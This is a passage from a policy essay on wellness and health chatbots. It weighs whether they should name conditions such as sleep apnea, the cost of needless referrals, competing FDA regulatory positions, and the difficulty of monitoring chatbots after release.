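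Naming possible diagnoses can also lead people to seek more urgent care than they need. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* quotes a participant who had been fairly sure that a problem wasn't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Some participants resolved such conflicts by choosing more urgent care. But *Exploring Laypersons’ Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* reports that users sometimes discard advice as unrealistic when it doesn't match their expectations, and so don't see anyone.

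That reaction is a particular danger in a wellness conversation because someone asking for a bedtime routine doesn't expect to hear about a disease, unlike someone who opens a symptom checker already suspecting that something is wrong. The chatbot should therefore name one condition, present it as a possibility and connect it to what the user said. A reason such as "because your partner hears your breathing stop" is likely to persuade the user more than a list of five disorders that begins with heart failure.

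None of these studies isolates the effect of naming the condition. DISCOVER compared a named condition with no feedback, and both of its feedback groups learned their result. A better experiment would give two randomly assigned groups the same referral, except that only one group's would include the words "sleep apnea", and then count how many people in each had a sleep test within three months. A company with millions of users could run it fairly cheaply, and the result would help FDA decide whether its rule on notices leaves patients worse off.

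### What needless referrals cost

The evidence on the harm from unnecessary referrals is mostly indirect. *CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary in 64.8% of the nonurgent cases in a January 2026 test, although the test forced the product to choose from four lettered answers. If a chatbot sent real users to the doctor that readily, those who went would lose time, some peace of mind, and perhaps money. Some people use a chatbot because they can't afford a visit, so an unnecessary one would hurt them the most.

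The number of wasted appointments depends on both the detector's accuracy and how many users follow its advice. The illustrative detector described earlier raises 670 alarms in 10,000 conversations, of which 180 are right and 490 are false. If 30% of users follow the advice, 54 people who need an assessment will get one, and 147 others will take up appointments they don't need. If a more persuasive message doubles the uptake, 108 people will get an assessment they need, but 294 appointments will be wasted, which is still nearly three for each useful one. Only a more accurate detector, or a good follow-up question, improves that ratio.

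A service that can also advise people to wait may reduce the burden on clinics. Among users of the Swiss telephone line who had intended to take their child to the emergency department, 52.2% accepted advice not to go. A chatbot that refers everyone loses this benefit. But staff on a good triage line ask questions until they know enough to reassure someone safely, and current chatbots are weak at this.

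### Three positions on product design

Companies disagree about how much of this a chatbot should attempt. The most cautious position is to stay strictly within wellness. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, Travers and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this position. All six authors work at Unmind, whose chatbot Nova offers general mental health support. The paper calls for clear rules for situations in which a user may come to harm, including referral to outside resources. It argues that a chatbot like Nova should not diagnose or treat anyone, or produce any output that would make it a regulated medical device.

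This position suits a company that wants predictable legal obligations, and Unmind has an obvious interest in it. But Parks and colleagues also think makers of wellness chatbots have an ethical duty, beyond what the law requires, to show systematically that their products are safe. The position's weakness is that avoiding every device-like output could rule out the sentence about sleep apnea. Parks and colleagues also concede that withholding digital tools may be riskier than offering them, because many patients otherwise receive no care.

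A company that wants to go further can seek authorization for its chatbot as a medical device. Martin and Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, want FDA to regulate health chatbots this way. The experts at FDA's November 2025 advisory meeting favored a narrower approach, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*. They called for distinguishing products sold directly to consumers from prescription products with clinical oversight.

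Authorization would let a chatbot name conditions openly and give users some assurance that someone had checked its claims. Doctors' organizations mainly want to settle who is responsible for those claims. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that provider groups were lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

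The makers are in the best position to test a chatbot, but they profit from a good result, so testing would still need independent graders. Authorization also suits a feature that screens for apnea much better than a chatbot that answers anything. It may become harder to get, since the law firm Crowell warns in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) that new guidance may bring heavier regulation of devices that deal directly with users.

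The most permissive position is to let chatbots give fuller medical help and monitor them closely after release. FDA raised a version of this when, according to Covington, it asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for robust monitoring afterward. That question concerns devices under FDA review, so it doesn't mean a general chatbot could skip review altogether.

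In its October 19 comment, ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, asked FDA to compare an AI device with the care a patient would realistically get without it (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In a rural area, that may be a six-month wait or no care at all. The group also supports supervised trial programs run with the states and plans that let a maker agree on future changes with FDA in advance.

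By that standard, a chatbot that identifies half of the users who have apnea might be worth having if nobody would otherwise ask about their sleep. But almost anything looks good compared with no care, so the comparison should also include simpler options, such as a chatbot that repeats the user's symptom and suggests telling a doctor. It should also account for what happens after the referral, because identifying apnea does less good if the user then waits six months for a test.

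The U.S. Chamber of Commerce takes a position between these two. In its comment, it asks FDA to decide first whether a function is a device, and then to scale its requirements to the risk, including controls after release. It wants the criteria to count the harm of sending people to care needlessly as well as the harm of failing to send them. It also recommends testing specific tasks, such as recognizing when escalation is warranted. Such testing is sensible even for products that FDA never reviews.

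Requiring less proof before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward works only if the monitoring happens, and companies have resisted it. When FDA asked earlier about tracking the real-world performance of AI devices, it received more than 100 comments. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, and medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it. Device companies asked FDA to rely on its existing rules instead of adding new ones.

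Monitoring a wellness chatbot would also be difficult. The company can see that its chatbot recommended a sleep test, but not whether the user had one or what it found. People who ignored the advice may never return to the app. Follow-up surveys miss most of them too; the response rate for the older triage tool was 5.9%. A serious monitoring program would need users' permission to contact them a few months later. It would also need clinicians to read a random sample of conversations in which the chatbot recommended nothing. Without that sample, the company would hear about false alarms from annoyed users but learn almost nothing about the people whose problems the chatbot missed.
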